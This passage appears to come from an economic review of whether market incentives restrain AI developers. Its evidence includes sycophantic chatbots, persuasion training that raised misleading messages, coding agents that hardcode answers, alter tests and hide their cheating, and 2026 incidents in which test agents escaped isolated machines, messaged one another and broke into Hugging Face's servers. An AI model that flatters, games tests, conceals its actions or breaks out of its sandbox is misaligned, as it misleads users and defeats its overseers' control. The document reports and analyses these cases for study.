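Pinter finds that firms in an economy with a single industry tend to install too much AI. An owner deciding whether to buy more capacity treats wages and the risk of disaster as fixed. But when all owners buy more, firms compete for the same workers and wages rise, which weakens the restraint on the AI agents. The agents also divert some of the new capacity, which makes a disaster more likely and further diversion more attractive. In one example, firms install 1 unit of capacity, although people would be best off with about 0.86.

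With two industries, the market can instead install too little AI in one of them. For example, one industry might make software and the other might make devices that need it. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, so agents at software firms have more reason to do useful work. The fall in diversion at software firms can outweigh any increase among device makers.

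In Pinter's numerical example, agents in one industry divert about 61% of their capacity and agents in the other divert 0.25%. People are better off if the industry with little diversion expands slightly or the other shrinks slightly. Across 27 variations, expanding the industry with little diversion made people better off in 25. It reduced total diversion in 14 of those 25, and in the other 11 the gain in production was worth the extra risk. The effect disappears if buyers can easily use one product in place of the other, because the price of the scarcer product then rises too little to change what the agents do.

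This complicates the case for a tax. Pinter considers one that firms would pay on each unit of AI capacity when they install it, and the government would return the revenue to households. Taxing only the industry with heavy diversion made people better off in the example, while taxing only the other industry made them worse off. An equal tax on both helped in all 27 variations, but the gain was small. A tax equal to 10% of the cost of installing another unit of capacity was worth about as much as a 0.047% increase in consumption. The right rate for each industry would depend on data that nobody has collected.

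In the model, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn a score for software that only appears to work. Each owner's verification reduces diversion, but part of the benefit goes to other firms, so owners may buy too little. However, when all firms verify more, useful production grows, wages rise, and useful work becomes less profitable. Owners would therefore buy slightly too much verification if there were no shared risk. With shared risk, they could buy too much or too little, depending on which effect is larger.

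The result is clearer when firms shift a little money from installing AI to verifying it. Better control over the agents makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output hardly changes at first, and the risk of disaster falls. Pinter finds that this shift makes people better off even when extra verification alone would not. So the market can produce the wrong balance between AI and control even when firms spend enough on control.

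The paper's most reassuring numbers are AI models' estimates, not measurements. Pinter asked four language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, three times each to estimate how AI agents would behave at 10,000 imaginary software firms over a year. Their central estimates imply that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a yearly probability of disaster between 0.1% and 1.3%. All twelve answers lead to a single equilibrium.

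Pinter points out that the low level of diversion is largely an input that the language models supplied. Language models may be poor at estimating how often systems like themselves would cheat. Two of the 36 scenarios the models described imply disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Even a central estimate of 1.3% a year adds up to a risk of about one in eight over ten years if nothing changes.

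### Measurements that could tell the models apart

The race model fits best if safety work takes long compared with the time separating one developer from the next, and if the first to release a system keeps much of its advantage. Researchers could measure how many weeks developers spend testing each model, and whether they spend fewer when a rival is about to release one. They would also need to know how many customers the first company wins and how many stay after its rivals catch up. If later companies usually do just as well, developers have much less reason to cut their tests short.

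To check Tsoy's model, researchers would need to know how much AI accidents cost the businesses that use AI systems, and whether those businesses pay more for safer systems. Contracts and prices could show this. A developer that could charge more after making its system safer would have the incentive Tsoy's model describes. Researchers would also need to estimate the harm to people other than the developer and its customers.

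Pinter proposes collecting data on how much capacity AI agents divert and how that amount changes with prices and the rules for rewarding the agents. A company could estimate the amount by checking a random sample of its agents' work in detail, though this would miss well-hidden diversion. Whether failures at different companies tend to happen together also matters, because if they are mostly independent, the feedback through shared risk is weak and the economy is unlikely to settle at a high level of diversion.

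More than one of the models could be right, because they describe different decisions. Travel agencies might compete to have the most reliable chatbot while the developers that supply them race to release the next system. A yearly decline in chatbot errors would then support Tsoy's account but be weak evidence of how carefully developers test for rare disasters. To judge that, researchers would need to estimate how much each additional month of testing lowers the probability of a disaster, which is very hard for an event that has not happened.

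## Whether buyers notice misaligned behaviour and turn away from it

Fear of losing customers restrains a developer only if customers notice a fault, dislike it and can do without the product. Evidence from chatbots, social media and coding agents suggests that each condition can fail.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was so sycophantic that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

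OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

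The new version generally did well in the automated tests before release. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it, judging by their ratings and usage. But some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the new version, a decision it later called wrong.

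OpenAI then watched early usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, so it changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called the episode a big story, said several journalists had already contacted him, and quoted OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted. OpenAI's published rules for its models included a section against sycophancy.

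The quick withdrawal supports the view that companies correct faults people complain about. However, OpenAI gave no figures for lost customers, so it's hard to know whether the company feared losing them, was embarrassed, or wanted its model to follow its own rules. Customers in the A/B test had also favoured the version that was later withdrawn. OpenAI afterwards promised to block releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality even when A/B tests looked good, in effect giving users' approval less weight.

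### Experiments with flattering chatbots

The April update was an extreme case of a common fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from before the update, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

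The researchers then ran two experiments on how this affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read an AI response that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

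The table shows how the answers of people who got the flattering version differed from those of people who got the critical one.

| Average answer | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the response's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
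| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

The journal *Science* published a larger version of the study in March 2026, with more than 2,400 participants. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants described the flattering and the critical AI as objective equally often, which suggests that they couldn't tell when an AI was flattering them. One reason may be that the models rarely said outright that the user was right. When one user asked about having spent two years pretending to his girlfriend that he was unemployed, a model called his actions "unconventional" and credited him with a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

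Some of the harm falls on someone other than the user, in this case the girlfriend, who may never get an apology. The user is satisfied and comes back, so this fault may increase sales, whereas the faults in Edelman's comparison with a bad employee would reduce them.

The size of the preference is uncertain. The critical chatbot in the second experiment had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so the experiment compared flattery with disapproval. People might prefer a tactful and honest adviser to either. Also, participants only said they would use the AI again, and nobody checked whether they did.

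But if the preference is real, a company would find it easily. In the second experiment, the two groups' ratings of how likely they were to return differed by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Judging by the spread of the answers, a test with roughly 170 users per version would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. It would not record how many of those users failed to apologise to someone. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy, because it encourages people to adopt and use their products.

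Stanford University reports that its researchers can modify models to make them less sycophantic, and that even having a model begin its answer with the words "wait a minute" makes it more critical. The main drawback for developers would be lower ratings and fewer return visits, not the engineering.

Users might change their minds if they could see the flattery. Cheng and colleagues compare this to losing trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere, and the reaction to the April update suggests that people object to blatant flattery. But Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Fortune (2026) that sycophantic responses affect even users who recognise them. According to The Decoder, telling participants that a response came from an AI made no difference either, though this did not tell them it was flattery. If people enjoy mild flattery and object only when it becomes obvious,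 a company that follows their ratings will tend to keep its system's flattery just short of obvious.

### Training language models to win sales, votes and engagement

Cheng and colleagues studied a fault that the models already had. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competing for an audience would create new faults. They had two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They trained the models on 1,024 examples of each kind of writing and tested them on another 1,024.

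For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions of its message. Twenty simulated people, each played by GPT-4o mini and given their own biography, chose between the versions and commented on both. In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

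El and Zou then had the trained and untrained models compete to be chosen by the audience, so a win rate above 50% meant training had helped. They also had GPT-4o check the messages for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results for text feedback, which on average produced the larger gains.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
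|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The rate of false or misleading messages rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric and posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour also became slightly more common. El and Zou count populist rhetoric as misalignment, but some voters and candidates would not consider it a fault.

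The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. In their abstract, El and Zou report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales figure comes from the simpler training method and the deception figure from text feedback. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

Such a small increase can't explain why the trained model won 5.9 percentage points more often, so most of the extra wins must have come from something else, such as better style. The deception looks more like a by-product of learning to persuade. A seller that discarded misleading pitches could probably keep most of the gain. In social media, Llama attracted more engagement while spreading less disinformation.

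The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with simple demographic profiles, training still raised win rates. Misleading sales pitches rose by an average of 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

A more basic limitation is that the simulated customers never received the products. After training, one pitch described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A real customer who found it wasn't silicone could return the case and leave a bad review. The simulation sets the chance of detection in the reputation formula to zero, which removes a seller's main reason to be honest. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge to penalise made-up claims.

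One of the results was also checked with people, who compared pairs of product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama models. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its win rate with the simulated audience. But these people didn't receive the products either, so the check shows that the pitches persuade people, not that customers would forgive a false one.

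Readers of news and political posts often can't check a claim the way a shopper can check a product when it arrives. In one example, the trained model's post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, while the article said at least 78. Hardly any reader would find out, so assuming a zero chance of detection is more realistic for social media than for shopping.

The supplier of a model can refuse to let customers train it this way. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or engagement.

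### Products that people buy but wish did not exist

People may also see the harm and buy the product anyway. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much they valued TikTok and Instagram, using real payments to encourage honest answers. Users would pay an average of 55 dollars for four weeks of access to TikTok, but only 39 dollars if fewer students on their campus used it, according to *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

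The researchers then asked the same users what they would pay for everyone on campus, themselves included, to lose access to TikTok for four weeks. They would pay an average of 24 dollars, or 43 dollars when students who didn't use TikTok were included. The most common reason for using a platform they wished did not exist was fear of missing out.

TikTok's owner would see a product that its users value at 55 dollars. The owner couldn't tell from sales that the same people would be happier if the product disappeared, and no user can make it disappear by leaving. A company in this position can even increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. The experiment covers only students and doesn't isolate the effect of the recommendation algorithms, but it shows that heavy use is poor evidence that a system serves its users' interests.

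The same can happen with AI. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month subscription, worth 60 dollars, to a leading AI model for their child's education. The parents named a price for each of several scenarios, with different shares of other teenagers in their state using AI. When that share went from 20% to 80%, the price they named rose by about 11 dollars, or more than 60%.

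All the parents read that AI improves students' writing while they use it. About half also read about a field experiment in which students who had unrestricted access to AI later scored nearly 20% lower on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it. On average, these parents switched from expecting AI to improve such skills to expecting it to damage them. They were still willing to pay as much as the other parents, but 57% of them said they would prefer a world in which no students could use AI, compared with 44% of the rest.

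Akerlof's market for lemons works well once buyers can recognise quality. Here the parents learned about the fault and bought the product anyway because they feared their child would fall behind. Like the client who hires the AI lawyer in Grace's example, each parent would bear all the disadvantages of abstaining and change almost nothing by it. Supporting a ban in a survey requires no sacrifice, so the 57% may overstate how many would accept one in practice. Some parents may also have planned to supervise their child's use.

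### How a tiny share of users becomes many people

Some failures affect so few users that even a company watching its sales closely would miss them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania when they talk to ChatGPT. It also estimates that about 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.15% may be emotionally attached to ChatGPT to an unhealthy degree.

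At the time, ChatGPT had roughly 800 million users a week. The Decoder calculated that these rates correspond to about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning, and 1.2 million with signs of emotional dependence. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together, and detecting such rare conversations produces false alarms.

The numbers also don't show that ChatGPT caused any of these problems, since every large population includes people in distress. But OpenAI is responsible for how ChatGPT responds to them. The company estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced the responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the problem. In a test using difficult conversations about mental health, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%. Everyday conversations are easier than those in the test, but the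 gain suggests that the version OpenAI released in August 2025 had plenty of room for improvement.

The market would have put very little pressure on OpenAI to make that improvement. If every user with signs of suicidal planning had left ChatGPT for good, the company would have lost about one user in 670. An A/B test wouldn't have helped much either. With 10,000 people trying each version, only about seven in each group would show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, too few to compare how the two versions responded to them.

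OpenAI found the problem by looking for it, with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. If buyers don't turn away, a company needs some other reason to look for such problems, such as concern for its users, bad publicity or lawsuits by users' families.

### Coding agents that game their tests

Business customers should be harder to fool, since a fault in their software costs them money. One common fault in AI systems that write code is reward hacking, a form of misalignment in which the system satisfies the rules of a task while defeating its purpose. For example, a programmer asks an agent for a function that calculates delivery charges and provides ten test cases. The agent can't get the function to work, so it writes one that looks up the ten expected answers. This function passes all the tests but is useless for any other delivery.

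Anthropic discussed this fault in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the safety report for a model released in February 2025. During evaluations, the company had noticed that the model sometimes returned the expected test values or changed the tests to match its own output, usually after several genuine attempts had failed. The report for its next generation of models, Anthropic (2025), included evaluations designed to measure reward hacking. On a programming forum, Taucher (2025) quoted that report's definition of reward hacking and its admission that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended towards it.

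Later models still cheated, though less in some tests. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, includes results for coding problems that no honest solution could pass. The table shows how often two Anthropic models cheated on these problems and on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer.

| Task and instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
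|---|---|---|
| Coding, no special instructions | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer, neutral instructions | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a computer, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The rates on ordinary work should be much lower, because most tasks have an honest solution. Still, a developer measured the fault and reduced it on these tests, much as Edelman predicted for misbehaviour that hurts the customer. A programmer who reviews the code can often see that the agent has altered a test, and one who doesn't will find out when the software fails. Customers therefore have reason to complain, and developers have reason to act on the complaints. But Anthropic found the problem in its own evaluations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the reports are better evidence that developers look for such faults than that lost sales forced them to look.

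Customers who dislike a fault may keep paying for the product. Suppose an agent saves a company 200 dollars per task but games the tests in 1% of tasks, and each case costs 5,000 dollars to fix. The cheating costs 50 dollars per task on average, so the company still gains 150 dollars. It would stop using the agent only if the cheating rate rose above 4%.

The company would pay up to 25 dollars more per task for an agent that cheated half as often. But it could hardly tell the two agents apart from its own experience, because in 100 tasks the worse agent would cheat about once and the better one once or not at all. To choose the better agent, the company would need someone to measure both on far more tasks.

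### The release of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access to its new model GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules. METR (2026) reported detecting a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited flaws in the testing software, extracted answers it was not supposed to see and tried to hide what it had done.

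When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that GPT-5.6 could handle tasks of about 11.3 hours, roughly the same as Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. When METR counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. The model cheated so much that METR considered neither figure reliable.

METR published its findings about the model's cheating on 26 June, the day OpenAI released the model to a group of trusted partners. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI's own safety report also acknowledged cases of cheating. OpenAI made the model available to the public thirteen days later, on 9 July, according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*.

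Business customers had a fair chance to learn about it. Enterprise DNA urged business leaders to read METR's findings before building anything on the model, and *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), in the trade publication eWeek, covered them in July. OpenAI had allowed the test and published its own admission, although its legal and communications staff had the right to approve METR's report before publication.

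The release shows that OpenAI did not expect the cheating to ruin the product's sales, but business customers may still have cared about it. Some may have stayed away, and others may have used the model only where a programmer checks its work. The number of customers who renewed their contracts, or who paid more for a model that cheated less, would be much better evidence of whether customers cared than a release date.

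METR's two estimates also show how buyers could end up rewarding cheating. Many buyers compare models by their published test scores. If a tester misses the cheating or counts it as success, the model that cheats most may look the most capable and attract the most customers. Those customers would then be paying extra for a model that will also cheat on their own tests.

### Which faults cost a developer customers

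Buyers are most likely to punish a fault that they can see and that harms them. The clearest cases are software that passes its tests but fails in use, and flattery so heavy that people find it ridiculous. Even then, buyers may keep the product if it helps them more than the fault harms them.

Buyers mostly ignore harm that is rare or that falls on someone else. A chatbot that responds badly to a few people in crisis can remain popular with everyone else. When the harm is that a user never apologises to someone, that person has no subscription to cancel. People can also know about a harm and keep buying because everyone around them does, as the parents who worried about AI in schools did.

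Buyers reward faults that seem like quality when they are choosing, such as mild flattery, a slightly exaggerated sales pitch or a test score earned by cheating. These faults are the hardest for the market to correct, because a company that removes them may lose customers to one that doesn't. The evidence is strongest for flattery, because real people preferred the flattering version even though it made them less willing to apologise. It is weaker for sales pitches, because deception contributed little to the sales gains and real customers can return what they bought.

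Publicity can turn a fault that appeals to users into one that puts them off. Flattery helped the April update in OpenAI's tests, but it became an embarrassment within days of release. This works on faults that are easy to recognise in a single conversation. Publicity would do much less about a small change in millions of people's willingness to admit they were wrong.

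## How AI companies acted when their own systems misbehaved

An AI company usually learns about its systems' faults before its customers do, because it runs them first. Its response tests the three views. A company that depends on customers' trust would be expected to hold back a system that might hurt them. If it bears too little of the harm to outsiders, it would go ahead with a system that puts only outsiders at risk. And if the most dangerous systems are the ones that pass their tests, the company may not realize it needs to decide whether to hold them back.

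The summer of 2026 produced unusually good evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The AI agents were supposed to work alone on isolated machines, but they found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another. While looking for answers, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

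According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general sale that month, also took part and copied private test data into a public dataset.

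The agents failed their operator as well as the victim. Most had already found the answer to their task by cheating, but they believed the test would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related system failure on 5 July didn't know how much this mattered. They closed the security holes they had found and let the tests resume, and within a week the agents were inside Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs and failed to act on them. Garfinkel hoped early failures would make people stop and look for the cause. At OpenAI, some employees saw an early failure, but what they knew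 didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. It said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so the next day, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

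The models OpenAI sells come with instructions, filters and monitoring that reduce misbehaviour, but the test ran without them. OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and software, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring the models' written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. It estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

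The protection was strongest where a failure would have reached paying customers, which looks like what the externality argument predicts. Part of this pattern has a more innocent explanation, because testing a model's most dangerous capabilities requires removing the safeguards that block them. But a monitor that only watches for trouble would not have distorted the results.

OpenAI's customers had no direct reason to leave, because the breach did not affect their data or the products they used. But OpenAI itself bore a real part of the risk, since by 19 July the agents had gained full control of one of its research clusters.

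### What OpenAI held back and what it released

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August.

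OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays" without quantifying either. It does give a figure for ongoing monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the model tests being monitored. This is strictly a safety cost, and a rival can avoid it by skipping the monitoring.

A second problem arose during the same weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. Critical is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards a model needs. By 1 September the company had decided that Astra reached that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them,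 without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI released the model anyway, as GPT-6 Astra, explaining in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of cases, and Astra never did.

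These are large improvements, but the first figure means that about one trick in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, leaving other filters to catch it. The second figure is a perfect score on a test that OpenAI designed after the breach. It is good evidence that Astra won't repeat that breach, but weaker evidence of how it will behave in situations nobody has thought to test.

OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and it warned other customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the interrupted work could include tasks unrelated to security. A flagged task stops if the customer has connected their own software to the model.

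This decision is hard to explain with the strongest version of the externality argument. A business whose overnight task stops halfway gains very little from a filter meant to keep other people from attacking a hospital. OpenAI made its product somewhat worse for paying customers, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. One possible reason is that the harm from an attack carried out with Astra would be concentrated and traceable, so OpenAI could expect blame from governments as well as customers.

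OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1, later in September. It was now selling one model that it believed would be critically dangerous without safeguards, and withholding another that did not reliably stay within its instructions. Both decisions are consistent with a company that accepts a dangerous ability if it thinks it can control who uses it, but is more reluctant to release a model that it can't control.

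### What Anthropic found in its own training

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside company's test environment was unintentionally connected. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests.

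Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that it also stopped using its higher-risk training environments (sets of practice tasks with a way of scoring the results) for several weeks, and that one other leading developer had already disclosed a training pause that summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) quoted the company as saying it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated machines on which the models run.

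Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February after finding signs of reward hacking. By spring it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Some faulty environments still remained because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

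Anthropic suspected that these faults had contributed to the summer's incidents, so it deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test machine and attacked other companies' systems, and it would also give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's ordinary models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.

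If the explanation is right, it supports the view that customers' interests protect other people too. Customers who buy a coding agent don't want it to cheat on their tests, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to remove cheating from its training long before anyone's servers were at risk. The same work would have made attacks on outsiders less likely.

Commercial incentives did not make Anthropic's checks complete, though. The company later wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and it has since added tests aimed at the behaviour. It had more reason than most to look for misalignment, and had done so since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It still learned of the most serious misbehaviour from incidents on other people's computers, as one would expect if a system can do well in tests while keeping a serious fault.

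Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in a campaign that began in April, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. That is a considerable sacrifice for a company selling to businesses, but Anthropic started the campaign because it thought its own exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic says the work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. OpenAI had a similar gap, and both companies protected their products and their own systems better than they protected outsiders from their tests.

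### A promise to stop and a decision to wait

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. The company pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped this pledge, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

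Anthropic's main justification was a collective-action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, so a company that stops alone may fall behind without making the world much safer. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan reasoned this way even though Anthropic's founders had made safety their reason for starting the company. His argument is almost exactly Grace's second premise, that people who expect others to take a risk anyway have less reason to hold back.

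OpenAI had a similar exception in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. In August 2026 it said it would revise the framework again, to cover training as well as release. Such an exception is reasonable if the rival's release has already done most of the damage, but it also lets the least careful developer influence how careful the others are.

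Anthropic still held models back after it dropped the pledge. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The November delay followed. The table compares the year's main delays.

| What the company held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
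| Anthropic: release of Mythos | February to June | Sales of other Claude models |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Sales of ChatGPT and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI: its largest training run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, some longer | Sales of Claude models |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
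| Anthropic: first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November | Smaller research projects and sales of recent models |

No company in these cases withdrew a product its customers were already using. Each delayed something it hoped to sell later, which mainly reduced its lead over rivals rather than its current revenue. OpenAI's restraint did not extend to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it kept on sale although the model had taken part in the breach. That decision may have been justified, because customers received the model with safeguards that the test had lacked.

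Anthropic's decision to delay the start of training from November to January has attracted the most doubt. The company said it would wait longer if its security and alignment were not good enough by then. It had reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was reassigning more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Lotz reported that no security incident had prompted the delay.

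Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or could check the new one, and that Anthropic alone would decide when it was ready. Meanwhile, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The newsletter accepted that the delay was real, because Anthropic had mentioned it in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The newsletter also said that Anthropic was holding back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

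Anthropic's old policy would have required it to stop at a fixed point, however close its rivals were. Now the company can choose when to wait and for how long. This difference matters most when waiting would hurt it commercially. Anthropic has so far chosen to wait several times, but none of those occasions shows what it would do if waiting meant losing its place among the leaders.

### What customers and investors did

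If misbehaviour makes customers trust a developer less, sales should have suffered in the summer of 2026. Total revenue is a poor measure of this effect, however. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes a company whose annualised revenue (the current pace of sales extended over a year) rose tenfold every year until it reached about 10 billion dollars. At that rate, revenue grows by about 21% a month. If a scandal drove away a tenth of such a company's customers overnight, less than three weeks of growth would make up for the loss, and the published figures might never show it.

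Rising revenue after the breaches would therefore not prove that customers were indifferent. Contract renewals would be better evidence here too, especially when compared with those of a developer that had no incident. It would also help to know whether customers moved their riskiest work elsewhere. Even a fall in revenue or renewals would not necessarily mean that the breaches drove customers away, since customers also leave over price or for a rival's better model.

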